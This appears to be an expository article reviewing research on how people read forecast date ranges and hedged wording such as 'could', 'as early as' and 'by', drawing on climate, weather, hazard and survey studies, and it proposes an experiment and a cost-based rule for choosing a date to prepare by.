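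Forecasts of an ice-free Arctic can be misread in both ways at once. In 2024 Céline Heuzé and Alexandra Jahn published *The first ice-free day in the Arctic Ocean could occur before 2030* in *Nature Communications*. In their simulations, the first such day came anywhere from three years after conditions like those of 2023 to some time after 2100. They then studied the nine simulations with the earliest dates to find out what could cause such an unlikely event. The title accurately describes those nine, but it gives only the early end of the full range. It also refers to a single day, whereas most earlier forecasts were for a monthly average, which becomes ice-free later. Shortening the title to "an ice-free Arctic by 2030" would therefore treat an early bound as the expected date and also change the event being forecast.

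In the 2018 IPCC report, Allen and colleagues tied a forecast about Arctic ice to temperature instead of a date. They expected one ice-free summer per century at 1.5°C of warming and at least one per decade at 2°C. To turn that into a date, a reporter would also need a forecast of when the world will reach each temperature, and would have to include the uncertainty in both forecasts.

Some wrong dates come from poor sourcing rather than from a misread range. In 2007 the IPCC stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued. It had taken the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated. No careful forecast contained that date. If a reader traces a date back and finds no range, method or calculation, the error is in the sourcing,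 and rewording the claim won't fix it.

### Dates that people remember too late

All the headlines so far either kept the original date or made it more alarming. A survey of British politicians suggests that people can also believe a date that is too late. In 2022 the IPCC reported that global greenhouse gas emissions would have to peak before 2025 to keep warming within 1.5°C. News outlets covered this widely, and one of the lead authors called it "a bit of a bombshell".

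Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*, asked 100 Members of Parliament about it in September and October 2023, and 2,002 members of the British public shortly afterwards. They told respondents that a 2022 IPCC report had given a date by which emissions must peak, and asked them to choose it from six options:

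| Year chosen | MPs | British public |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (correct) | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| 2030 | 30.8% | 31.8% |
| 2035 | 23.3% | 19.8% |
| 2040 | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| 2045 | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 2050 | 16.3% | 19.5% |

About 31% of MPs chose 2040 or later. The right answer was given by 26.5% of Labour MPs and 8.6% of Conservatives. The researchers surveyed more than 7,200 members of the public in countries including Canada, Chile and Germany, according to the Tyndall Centre, the climate research centre where they work. The share who chose 2025 was 11% in Canada, 14% in Chile and 10% in Germany.

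The survey is good evidence that few MPs knew the date, but weaker evidence that their memories had drifted. The correct answer was the earliest option, so every wrong answer had to be too late. Someone choosing at random would have picked 2025 about 17% of the time, slightly more often than the MPs did, and 2040 or later half the time, considerably more often than they did. The MPs therefore weren't simply guessing, and they leaned towards the earlier years. Kenny and Geese also can't tell whether an MP had forgotten the date, had never heard it, or had heard it and confused it with something else.

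Some MPs who answered 2050 may have confused the peak in emissions with net zero. Five times as many MPs chose 2050 as chose 2045, and Kenny and Geese suggest that some of them were thinking of the country's legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. Emissions have to peak long before they reach net zero. The researchers didn't ask MPs how they had chosen, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

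## What experiments show about reading ranges of numbers and dates

The 2023 headlines show how writers treated a range of dates, but not how readers interpret one. None of the experiments below tested this directly, which would mean showing people a forecast such as "2037–2109", asking when they expect the event, and counting how many name a year close to 2037. Some asked how people read ranges of temperature or rainfall. Others gave people a range of dates but asked how worried they were, or gave them a time window and asked how likely the event was at various points in it. They therefore provide only indirect evidence on whether people take the early bound for the expected date, and some of that evidence suggests they don't.

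### Taking the ends of a range for definite values

Readers can misread a range by not noticing that it expresses uncertainty. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, tested weather forecasts that gave one range for the day's high temperature and another for the night's low. Each range had an 80% chance of containing the temperature. The researchers drew each range as a bracket, with the best single forecast in the middle and the bounds at the ends, and added a key that explained each number in plain words.

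In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli (2021) describe asking participants for the most likely daytime high and nighttime low in a forecast that used brackets to show uncertainty. The right answer was the number in the middle of each bracket, but 36% of participants gave the top of the bracket for the high and the bottom for the low. They thought the bracket showed how far the temperature would rise and fall during the day, so they mistook its unlikely ends for the forecast. This is a deterministic construal error, which means reading a display of uncertainty as definite values. It also led participants to make worse decisions about when to issue heat and freeze warnings.

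The researchers first thought they had drawn the forecast badly. They tried a dashed bracket and a bar with blurred ends, both of which visualization experts recommend for showing uncertainty. They also turned the bracket round so that people would probably read the best forecast first, and moved the key inside the forecast. The error rate stayed about the same. Participants still made the error when a separate line joined the forecast high to the forecast low, which should have made it clear that the bracket meant something else. Some even made it when the display gave only the best forecast and a plus-or-minus figure, although the error then required arithmetic.

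When the researchers removed the picture and gave the same information as text, the error almost disappeared, and 94% of participants identified the right numbers. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) studied a wider public in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* and also found that leaving out the picture eliminated the error. Differences in numeracy only partly explained the misunderstandings in their study.

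The weather experiments are the best evidence here that people mistake the end of a range for the forecast, but they differ from headlines about dates in two important ways. Participants made the mistake because weather websites often show a daily high and low, which they expected to see. News stories also tend to give date ranges as text, the format in which participants made the error least often.

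Readers can still make this error when a forecast is given in text. Joslyn and Savelli cite a survey in which most German respondents took a 30% chance of rain to mean that it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Readers can also take a range of dates as something definite. "The currents will collapse between 2037 and 2109" could describe a process that begins in 2037 and is complete by 2109. A reader who understood it that way would see nothing improbable about the collapse starting in 2037.

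People make a similar mistake with hurricane maps. The cone on these maps widens because the storm's path gets harder to predict, but many people think it shows the storm growing. Researchers have found the same mistake among emergency managers. People may read date ranges this way too, but that is only a guess, and it is more plausible for slow changes, such as the loss of sea ice, than for something that happens on a single day.

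Joslyn and Savelli think people make the error because one definite outcome is easier to think about than several possible ones. This could explain why a reader replaces a range with a single date, but not which date the reader picks. In the weather experiments, the question suggested which end to choose, and people gave the top of the bracket when asked for a high and the bottom when asked for a low. A reader of a climate forecast who wonders how soon the event could happen might settle on the early bound for the same reason. A reader who just wants to know when it will happen has no such reason to prefer either end.

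Expertise doesn't reliably prevent the error. In one study that Joslyn and Savelli describe, a third of professional weather forecasters thought a deeper red on a chart of rain probability meant more rain rather than a higher chance of rain.

They also argue that most studies could not have detected the error, because the researchers told participants at the start that the display showed uncertainty. The same problem would affect a study of dates. Asking "How likely is a collapse by 2037?" reveals that a collapse by 2037 is only a possibility. A better test would begin with an open question about what the forecast means. It would also show each participant only one version, since a version that makes the uncertainty obvious can change how people read the next one.

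These misreadings are a poor argument for publishing a single number instead. In the weather experiments, people who saw only one temperature expected a wider spread of outcomes than people who saw the 80% range. The range also improved decisions about freeze warnings, even though most participants in related research couldn't explain what the interval was. These benefits may not carry over to dates, because people have a lifetime's experience of errors in weather forecasts but none of errors in forecasts of an ocean collapse.

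### How people spread probability inside a range

Readers who recognize a range as uncertain still have to guess how likely the values inside it are. Rinne and Mazzocco, who devised the rainfall example used earlier, studied how 194 psychology students made this guess. Each student read about four towns and saw a range for each one, which had a 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% chance of containing next year's rainfall. The students then estimated the chance that the rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. All four ranges came from bell curves with about the same spread, so the correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86% for every town.

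The researchers checked whether each student's answers best fitted a bell curve, a curve with a sharper peak, or a flat distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely.

| Range shown | Bell curve | Sharper peak | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79 students | 83 | 32 |
| 75% | 78 | 68 | 48 |
| 90% | 54 | 55 | 85 |
| 95% | 38 | 62 | 94 |

With the 95% range, the kind research papers usually print, a flat distribution best fitted the answers of almost half the students. On average, those students put the chance of being within 6 inches about 20 percentage points too low. Being good at mathematics didn't help, since a flat distribution fitted best with this range for 52% of the students with the highest test scores and 35% of those with the lowest.

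Treating every value in a range as equally likely gives the ends too much weight. In the earlier rainfall example, someone who spreads the 95% evenly over the range gives the outermost two inches on each side about 16% of the probability, three times the correct amount.

The sorting into shapes is rough, because Rinne and Mazzocco fitted each curve to only three answers and told the students to spend no more than 15 to 20 seconds on each. Other evidence is mixed. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study of tornado warnings in which people assumed that the risk was about even throughout the warning area, although it is usually higher in the north-east corner. They also describe a study by Tak and colleagues in which most people inferred something like a bell curve from pictures of a range, while the less numerate leaned towards a flat distribution. That result is hard to reconcile with the students'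 test scores, so the format or the subject probably has a large effect on how people read a range.

Even someone who thought every year from 2037 to 2109 was equally likely would expect the event around 2073, the middle of the range, rather than in 2037.

Reading a lopsided forecast's range as flat, with every year equally likely, can make the event seem later than the forecaster meant. In the earlier invented forecast, spreading the probability evenly over the 80% range gives each year about 2.3%, but the forecaster gives the first twelve months of the range 5.4%. A flat reader would also take the middle of the range for the median date and so put the median almost nine years too late. If people do read date ranges as flat, they should underrate the early years of forecasts like this one, which is the opposite of what the headlines did.

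### Whether a range of dates makes people more worried

Another group of experiments gave people actual ranges of dates, but measured how concerned they were, not when they expected the event. The same uncertain forecast of rising temperatures can be given as a range of temperatures for a chosen year, such as warming of 1.6–2.4°C by 2065, or as a range of years for a chosen amount of warming, such as at least 2°C some time between 2054 and 2083.

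The psychologists Timothy Ballard and Stephan Lewandowsky expected the range of years to worry people more. A range of temperatures lets an optimistic reader focus on the mild end, whereas a range of years leaves only the timing of the warming uncertain.

In *When, not if*, Lewandowsky and Ballard (2014) showed people projections for temperature, sea level, ocean acidity and Arctic ice. Some participants saw a range of outcomes, and others saw a range of dates, worded like "as early as 2040 or as late as 2080". Those who saw dates were more concerned. In a second experiment, people played repeated games with a simulated economy and spent more on reducing the threat when its timing was uncertain than when its size was.

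The misreading in the headlines could produce the same result, because a disaster expected in 2040 is more alarming than one expected in 2060. But Ballard and Lewandowsky's own explanation could also produce it, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from a rating of concern.

Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015) found that, among 189 people who passed the attention checks, those who saw a range of dates judged climate change more serious and supported government action more strongly. This effect has not held up well. *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?* (Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019) reports two failed conceptual replications, which are tests of the same idea with different materials. Both original authors took part in the new work and had expected to confirm their finding, so hostility to the idea can't explain the failure.

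The first replication recruited 513 American adults and used only the projections for temperature and sea level. It also fixed a flaw in the original study, which introduced the range of outcomes in about 270 words and the range of dates in about 120. Some people saw projections for around 2065 and others for around 2035, because the researchers thought nearer dates would cause more concern.

The second replication moved to invented diseases and dropped the graphs, and the researchers published their plan of analysis in advance. They analysed answers from 214 people, who read about five diseases each. For example, participants read either that between 9 and 14 of every 100 adults in Africa would have "Laerosis" by 2027, or that the figure would reach 12 in 100 between 2025 and 2030. In both replications, people rated from 1 to 9 how certain they were that the projection would come true and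 how much it concerned them:

| Replication and rating | Range of outcomes | Range of dates |
|---|---|---|
| First, distant projections: certainty | 6.02 | 5.64 |
| First, distant projections: concern | 5.86 | 5.86 |
| First, nearer projections: certainty | 5.74 | 4.94 |
| First, nearer projections: concern | 6.33 | 5.88 |
| Second: certainty | 5.76 | 5.81 |
| Second: concern | 5.73 | 5.78 |

The averages for the first replication come from 111 participants who passed every attention check. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the larger ones ran against the original finding.

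The second replication gives the clearer evidence that the format makes no difference. Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. For both certainty and concern, the data were about 11 times more probable if there was no effect.

The first replication's results are less clear. One analysis gave a Bayes factor of about 3 in favour of some difference in certainty between the two formats. Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues don't discuss this result. If the difference is real, the averages suggest that a range of dates made people less certain. A broader comparison, which dropped the format and the distance of the projections together, favoured no effect, weakly for certainty and strongly for concern.

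If people generally took the early bound for the expected date, a range of dates should have alarmed them more. The replications are therefore evidence against that misreading, but only weak evidence, because concern hardly responded to dates. Moving the projections from around 2065 to around 2035 made no significant difference, though the nearer projections also described smaller changes, which may have cancelled out the effect of the date. If concern didn't measurably change with a thirty-year shift, it probably wouldn't show whether a reader had mistaken 2054 for the expected date of something forecast for 2054–2083. In the Laerosis example, the whole range was only about five years long, so confusing its early bound with its middle would hardly matter.

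The first replication also included a small comprehension test. Participants practised on a graph of emperor penguin numbers. In the version with a range of dates, one label marked 2050 as the earliest likely year for the population to fall to 2,000 pairs, and another marked 2080 as the latest. Participants then answered two questions about their graph, such as how likely there were to be 1,000 pairs in 2090.

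Only 36% of participants answered both questions correctly, even though they had just seen a graph that included an explanation of what the band and its ends meant. These questions were the closest these studies came to testing whether people understand a range of dates, but Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues don't report which wrong answers people gave. Many of the wrong answers may have come from carelessness, since only about 36% of participants passed all three attention checks.

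### Where people place an event in a time window

Research on natural hazards comes closer to measuring when people expect an event. For *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events* (2011), Doyle, Johnston and colleagues surveyed 179 people. About half were scientists, and most of the others worked in fields such as emergency management, local government and the emergency services.

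One question gave a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption over the next ten years and told participants that it was 1 January of year 1. They rated how likely an eruption was in that year and in years 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15, using seven terms from "extremely unlikely" (1) to "virtually certain" (7). One group read "in the next 10 years" and the other "within the next 10 years". The average ratings were:

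| Wording | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 4.60 | 4.76 | 4.92 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 4.77 |
| "within" | 4.71 | 4.79 | 4.85 | 4.90 | 4.89 | 4.55 |

In the group that read "in", 23 people rated an eruption as more likely in year 10 than in year 1, 6 rated it as less likely, and 45 gave the two years the same rating. In the group that read "within", the numbers were 16, 8 and 48. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Doyle and colleagues conclude that some people shift the event towards the end of the window, and they worry that this could delay action in a crisis. They describe the result as preliminary because it comes from a single example.

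They treat a higher rating for year 10 as a mistake because they assume the chance is equal in every year, which the forecast itself doesn't establish. A rising rating would also be correct for anyone who thought the question was whether the volcano would have erupted *by* that year. But people who understood it that way should have rated year 15 highest, and on average participants rated it lower than year 10.

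The ratings for the first year seem more surprising than the difference between years. If the risk is the same every year, a 68–88% chance over ten years is about 11–19% a year. That counts as "unlikely" on the older IPCC scale from which the researchers took their terms. But about 65% of the "within" group and 58% of the "in" group rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher.

Many participants seem to have applied the chance for the whole decade to each year. Doyle and colleagues don't discuss this, and people use words like "likely" loosely, so someone should test it again with numerical answers. People may do the same with weather forecasts. Grounds and colleagues found that people asked about parts of a forecast separately gave chances that added up to more than 100%.

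If people do this with date ranges, they will think the event is likely around the early bound, which is half of the misreading in the headlines. But they won't necessarily expect it then, because they will think it just as likely in later years.

Later studies confirmed the shift towards the end of the window. In *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues found it for windows of less than a week, which matter most for emergency warnings. With these short windows, the word "within" no longer reduced the shift, and scientists did not differ significantly from non-scientists.

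McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015), in *A tale of two cities*, asked 102 people in Wellington and 98 in Christchurch about earthquakes. They rated the risk of a Wellington earthquake as higher towards the end of a 50-year window. Their estimates for a large aftershock in Christchurch rose at first and then levelled off. People's stated likelihood of preparing stayed constant across the window, so the time when people think an event is most likely is a poor guide to when they will act.

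It is wrong to expect an aftershock late in the forecast range, because the risk is highest at the start. After a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in New Zealand's Cook Strait in July 2013, scientists put the chance of another above magnitude 6 at 30% within a week and 20% within 24 hours, according to the NZ Herald. About two-thirds of the week's risk fell on the first day. The 24-hour period was an "anchoring" window, a shorter one that forecasters add so that people don't put off preparing.

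Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, tested the anchor by surveying people who had been in the area, about 200 of them according to the newspaper. It reduced the shift for the one-week forecast, but people given a one-year forecast with a seven-day anchor still thought an earthquake more likely towards the end.

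The hazard studies suggest that people lean towards the late end of a window. But a window such as "in the next ten years" starts today and names only its end, whereas "as early as 2025" names only the first date and "2037–2109" names both. People may be drawn to whichever date a forecast names, which would explain both the late shift in the hazard studies and the early dates in the headlines. This explanation also fits the success of the 24-hour anchor, which named a nearer date. It fits the one-year forecast less well, because that forecast named a nearer date too and the shift remained.

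## What experiments show about "could", "as early as" and "by"

If readers are drawn to whichever date a forecast names, the choice of date in a headline matters a great deal. A news story might report the invented forecast from earlier as "It could happen as early as 2030". That sentence is true, because the forecaster gives the event about an 11% chance of happening by the end of 2030. But "could" only requires a chance above zero, so "It could happen as early as 2028" would also be true, with a chance of about 2%.

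A reader can't tell from the sentence why the writer picked 2030, and may reasonably guess that the event will happen around then. Listeners generally assume that speakers tell them as much as they need to know, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, applies this to forecasts that give only one bound. Warming of "at least 1.5 degrees" could mean any amount from 1.5 upwards, but listeners should expect a figure close to 1.5, such as 1.7, because a speaker who expected much more would have named a higher number. Similarly, a reader may suppose that a writer who expected the event in 2039 would have said 2039.

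The same reasoning applies to "by". Someone who expected an event in 2035 would normally say "by 2035", so "by 2050" suggests a date not long before 2050. If readers think this way, both "as early as" and "by" lead them to expect the event near the named date, although one phrase introduces the start of a range and the other the end. But this reasoning depends on readers assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful, and readers who think headline writers choose the most dramatic date have no reason to assume that.

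### "Can" and the top of the range

Psychologists used to study words such as "possible" by giving people a sentence with a number in it and asking how probable the outcome was. Karl Halvor Teigen, a psychologist at the University of Oslo, and his colleagues instead showed people how often each outcome had occurred and asked which outcome belonged in the sentence.

Teigen and Filkuková (2013) ran four experiments of this kind in *Can > Will*. In one example, laptop batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants typically wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5 hours, the longest time recorded. They followed the same pattern for good and bad outcomes. In a fifth experiment, listeners took "can" to mean that the outcome was not only possible but fairly probable. The extremity effect is this combination of speakers using "can" for the highest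 values in a range and listeners taking those values to be fairly probable.

Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, measured how strong the pattern is for "possible" and "certain". Fifty people recruited online saw bar charts of battery life, weight lost on a diet and how much jeans shrank. For each chart they completed two sentences, one beginning "It is possible" and the other "It is certain". Between 73% and 77% gave the highest value as possible, and between 76% and 80% gave the lowest as certain. Among those who chose to add a modifier, about three-quarters used "up to" in the "possible" sentence and "at least" in the "certain" one.

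In charts like these, the highest value comes up only about 5–10% of the time. But when the researchers told 43 Norwegian students that it was "possible" for a battery to last three hours, the students thought on average that the speaker meant a probability of about 53%.

The pattern changed only slightly when Juanchich and colleagues varied the shape of the distribution. It did not appear when the sentence used a numerical probability instead of a word, which suggests that "a 10% chance by late 2030" would be safer than "could happen by late 2030".

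Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found the extremity effect in climate forecasts too. In five experiments, participants saw graphs and statements about future warming, sea-level rise and related topics. They used "can" for the highest values, however likely those values were, and believed that outcomes described this way had a substantial chance of happening. The effect appeared in Norwegian and English, and also with "could", "may" and "possible". The wording in these experiments is the closest to that of the Atlantic headlines, although the forecasts were about amounts rather than dates.

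In Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota's 2017 study of sea-level forecasts, participants chose 45 cm as a "possible" rise, although it made up only 10% of the distribution they were shown. The same participants then put its chance at 50%. Readers who did this with dates would take a 10th percentile date for the median. In the invented forecast, they would think the event had an even chance of happening by late 2030, about eight years too early.

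Two true sentences about one outcome can also leave opposite impressions. In his lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) describes telling a class about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When he asked them to complete "it is possible to win …", 80% wrote $1,000. When he then gave them "it is almost impossible to win …", they wrote $1,000 again. A reporter could likewise write that the event in the invented forecast "could happen by the end of 2028" or that it "almost certainly won't happen by the end of 2028", and both would be accurate.

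### When people choose their own words

All these experiments gave participants the word and asked them for the number. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) studied what people say when they can choose both. Juanchich and Teigen had helped to establish the extremity effect, and the team preregistered all eight experiments.

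In the first experiment, 114 British residents saw the charts for batteries and jeans and filled in both blanks in a sentence such as "It is … that the battery in a Comfor computer will last for … hours". Most gave the middle value, which was also the most common one on the chart, and the word they used most often was "likely". More than a quarter of the sentences made no sense, so the researchers discarded them and repeated the experiment with lists to choose from. A third version used lopsided charts, in which the most common value was not the middle one.

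After completing each sentence, participants estimated the probability of the outcome they had named:

| Version | People | Named an extreme value (batteries, jeans) | Average probability they gave (batteries, jeans) | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 114 | 15%, 15% | 64%, 64% | about 30% |
| Choice from lists | 121 | 18%, 23% | 67%, 61% | about half the estimate |
| Lists, lopsided charts | 84 | 6%, 15% | 63%, 59% | 27% at most |

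People therefore have no general preference for extreme values. In a fourth experiment, 225 people gave a range instead of a single number. About 80% included the most common values, and only 1–2% chose a range of only extreme ones.

This is good evidence that most people would not summarize a forecast as "could happen as early as 2030" unless someone gave them the wording. But they might not give the median date instead. With the lopsided charts, 70% of participants named the most common value for batteries and 63% for jeans, while only 16% and 12% named the middle value. Someone who summarized the invented forecast this way would give its most likely year, 2032, which is almost seven years before the median date.

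The participants also thought the outcome they had named was about twice as probable as it was, even when that outcome was ordinary. They might have meant "at least 2.5 hours", which would be more probable than exactly 2.5 hours. To check this, Juanchich and colleagues asked 91 people what "likely" meant in such a sentence. For batteries, 70% chose "about" 2.5 hours, 21% "at least" and 9% "at most". For jeans, 84% chose "about". People who took the number as a bound didn't give reliably higher probabilities than the others, so this explanation accounts for little of the error.

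They had also read the charts correctly. In the experiment with ranges, people who had chosen only the most common interval could say almost exactly how many of the tested batteries fell inside it, but when asked for the probability, they overestimated it by about 38 percentage points. The researchers suggest that after calling an outcome "likely", people may have given it a probability high enough to fit the word.

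If readers do this too, any single date will seem more certain than it is. "Likely around 2057" would then have left them overconfident about 2057, but it would at least have given them the central estimate the Ditlevsens originally published.

In six studies with 2,228 participants, reported in *What is a “likely” amount*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) found that people use "likely" for values at the centre of a distribution, however improbable those values are. In his lecture, Teigen reports that in a study about the cost of a road, 79% of participants called a cost of 100–110 million "likely", although its probability was 16%. Few said the same of equally probable costs at either end of the distribution. A reader of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C could easily miss that "likely" there meant a probability of at least 66%.

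### How much of the extremity effect survives

The 2023 results limit the extremity effect to particular words, but they don't show that it is absent from headlines. In the lopsided battery task, four of the nine participants (44%) who chose "unlikely", "possible" or "certain" paired it with an extreme value, compared with 1% of those who chose another word. With so few people, the 44% is very uncertain, but the direction agrees with the earlier work. Those participants did not overestimate the probability of their outcome more than the others did.

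The results show little about how often people would choose "could". The sentences in these experiments began "It is …", which can't be followed by "can" or "could", so participants couldn't choose the word that headlines use. They also had no audience to interest, whereas headline writers do.

In a later experiment in the same paper, the researchers showed 93 people three statements about how long the same product's batteries would last, one each for "on average", "up to" and "at least". They did the same for how much jeans would shrink. People found the maximum more interesting than the average but rated the average as more useful, though for batteries the difference in usefulness could have been chance. This suggests that a writer competing for attention has a reason to give an extreme value that somebody who only wanted to summarize the chart would avoid.

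An editor who checks only whether a sentence is true will probably let "could happen as early as 2030" through. When 86 people judged statements against the charts, 84% accepted that it was "possible" for a battery to last 3.5 hours, the longest any had lasted. Only 12% accepted that one "may" last 4 hours, so most could tell a possible outcome from one that had never occurred.

The extremity effect therefore seems real but narrower than the early papers implied. People tend to pair "could" with extreme values, and listeners overestimate how likely those values are, but most people don't choose extremes when they describe a forecast in their own words.

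### Turning an interval into a phrase

When people shorten an interval to a phrase, the part they choose to mention can reveal their opinion. Kause, Townsend and Gaissmaier (2019), in *Framing Climate Uncertainty*, asked 512 people to choose words for a confidence interval describing how climate change would affect winter rain and snow. Those who thought the change was more severe tended to choose a phrase that expressed concern. The choice was also associated with political affiliation and environmental values.

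The researchers then tested the phrases on 385 other people. Those who read the concerned version rated the change as more severe than did those who read the unconcerned one. Two pilot studies, with 298 and 393 people, had similar results. Both versions gave the same interval, so readers picked up some of the communicator's attitude from the phrase.

Phrases such as "more than" and "less than" mention only one bound of a range, and the choice of bound can change how large the quantity seems. Teigen's review gives the example of a product whose price is between $100 and $150. "At least $100" suggests that it is expensive, while "less than $150" suggests that it is affordable, even though $100 is the smaller number. People compare the price with the bound they are given, and the wording leads them to think of prices above or below it.

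The wording around a date bound may therefore matter as much as the bound itself. "As early as 2037" and "not before 2037" both give 2037 as the first date in the range, but "as early as" sounds urgent and "not before" sounds reassuring. "By 2109" gives the last date in the range, yet it can also sound urgent because it draws attention to the years before 2109. These examples extend Teigen's account to dates, and none of the studies he reviews tested them.

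Words can also draw attention to the chance that an event will happen or to the chance that it won't. Teigen describes a 1999 experiment about a patient who was considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants said they would advise her to try it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. Of participants given only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment.

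"The currents could collapse by 2037" may work like "some possibility", by making people think about the collapse. It could therefore make them more willing to act even if it doesn't change when they expect the collapse. This is another reason not to infer from people's alarm that they have misread the forecast.

Replacing "could" with "unlikely" also has a drawback. In his lecture, Teigen mentions newer work by Juanchich and others, who found that people tend to disregard low-probability events when a forecaster calls them "unlikely". That would be a mistake if a 10% chance of disaster justified preparing for it.

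"Can" can also make a danger sound less worrying than a percentage does. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkukova and Teigen, 2012) reports five experiments on claims about products such as cosmetics and drugs. Participants found positive claims with "can" more persuasive than the corresponding percentages, but found negative ones, such as a warning that a drug can have a side effect, less discouraging. People might therefore worry less when they read in a headline that the currents "could" collapse than when they read the probability, even if "could" also leads them to overestimate it.

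### From amounts to dates

Most of these experiments tested amounts, while the headlines give dates. Applying the extremity effect to "as early as 2025" assumes that people treat the earliest date as they treat the highest amount for batteries and sea level. That seems natural for a threat, since sooner is worse. But the earliest date also means the shortest wait, which is the *lowest* number on a scale of years. If people simply associate "could" with large numbers, they should complete "the currents could last until …" with the latest date in the range, and the effect would push readers towards a date that is too late.

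Løhre and Teigen (2014), in *How Fast Can You (possibly) Do It*, tested something similar with both speakers and listeners in three experiments on how long tasks take. People gave high estimates when a statement was about the time a task "possibly" takes. They gave low estimates when it was about what a person can "possibly" do, because the statement was then about speed, and a shorter time was a greater achievement. When "certainly" replaced "possibly", people gave low estimates for the first kind of statement and high estimates for the second.

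A headline about how soon the currents could collapse resembles a statement about speed, so the experiments support treating the early date as the extreme one. They also suggest that this depends on the wording, since "How long could the currents hold out?" would lead people to the latest date in the same forecast. The support is only partial, because somebody doing a task is usually trying to finish it, whereas nobody is trying to make the currents collapse. Most people also have a much better sense of how long a job takes than of how long an ocean current lasts.

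The audience affects the choice too. In an experiment that Juanchich and colleagues describe, people said what rent a flat could fetch. They gave the highest figure to someone who wanted to let out a flat, and most gave the lowest to someone looking for one. By the same logic, someone warning about a collapse would choose the early date, and someone playing down the danger might choose the late one.

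This plausibly explains how "as early as 2025" got into the headlines, but it is a weaker explanation of what readers understood from them. "As early as" marks the date as the start of a range, which "can" alone does not, and some readers may take that into account. None of these experiments tested how many do.

### A direct test

Researchers could settle much of this with one experiment that gives different groups the same forecast in different words. The forecast should be about an invented event, so that readers' existing beliefs about the climate or technology don't affect their answers. Its early bound, its median date and the middle of its range should be far apart, so that an answer shows which one the reader had in mind. The earlier invented forecast would work, because its three dates are late 2030, the start of 2039 and around the end of 2047.

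| Group | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Early bound | The event could happen as early as 2030. |
| Median date | There is an even chance that the event will have happened by the start of 2039. |
| Full range | There is an 80% chance that the event will happen between late 2030 and the start of 2065. |

The weather experiments suggest that each reader should see only one version and first say, in their own words, when they expect the event. They would then give the date by which they think it has a 50% chance of having happened, or say that the chance never reaches 50%. Before collecting answers, the researchers would also need to decide how close to 2030 an answer must be to count as naming the early bound.

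The median group sees the right answer, so its results show how many people can answer this kind of question at all. The early-bound group can't work out the right answer, because 2030 is the only date its members see. If many of them name 2030, the headline has left them with a false expectation, but they haven't misread anything. A reader in the full-range group who names 2030 has seen both ends of the range and still mistaken the first for the expected date.

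Two more groups could test the assumptions about wording. One would read that the event "will very likely happen by the start of 2065", to see whether "by" moves answers towards the late date. The other would read that the event "could take until 2065 to happen", to see whether "could" does the same when the sentence is about how long something takes.

The experiment needn't be very large. Suppose 30% of the early-bound group name the bound and 20% of the full-range group do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need about 293 readers in each group, or roughly 880 for the three main groups. If they compare the early-bound group with both of the others and split the 5% between the two comparisons, they need about 355 in each. The 30% is only a guess for planning. If just 10% of the early-bound group name the bound and the full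 range halves that, a single comparison requires about 435 readers per group.

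## When the early date is the right one to use, and what its passing shows

Someone who acts as if an event will come at the early bound may have read the forecast correctly. A family that packs the car two days before a hurricane could arrive may expect it to come later, or to miss them, and still be right to pack. The forecast alone determines when to expect an event, but when to be ready also depends on how bad it would be to prepare too early or too late.

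### Choosing a date to be ready by

Suppose each year of being late costs L and each year of being early costs E. For a flood barrier, L could be the yearly damage if the floods start before it is ready, and E the yearly upkeep before anyone needs it. F(t) is the probability that the event happens by date t.

Now consider planning to be ready a month later than t. If the event has already happened by t, which has probability F(t), the delay adds a month's worth of L. Otherwise it saves a month's worth of E. Delay pays as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected loss, so the best date is the one where they are equal:

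L × F(t) = E × (1 − F(t)), which gives F(t) = E/(E + L)

If L is nine times E, the answer is 1/10, so the best date is the 10th percentile date. For the invented forecast used earlier, the rule gives these dates:

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Be ready by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One-third as much | 75th percentile date | start of 2049 |
| The same | Median date | start of 2039 |
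| 3 times as much | 25th percentile date | mid-2033 |
| 9 times as much | 10th percentile date | late 2030 |
| 39 times as much | 2.5th percentile date | early 2029 |

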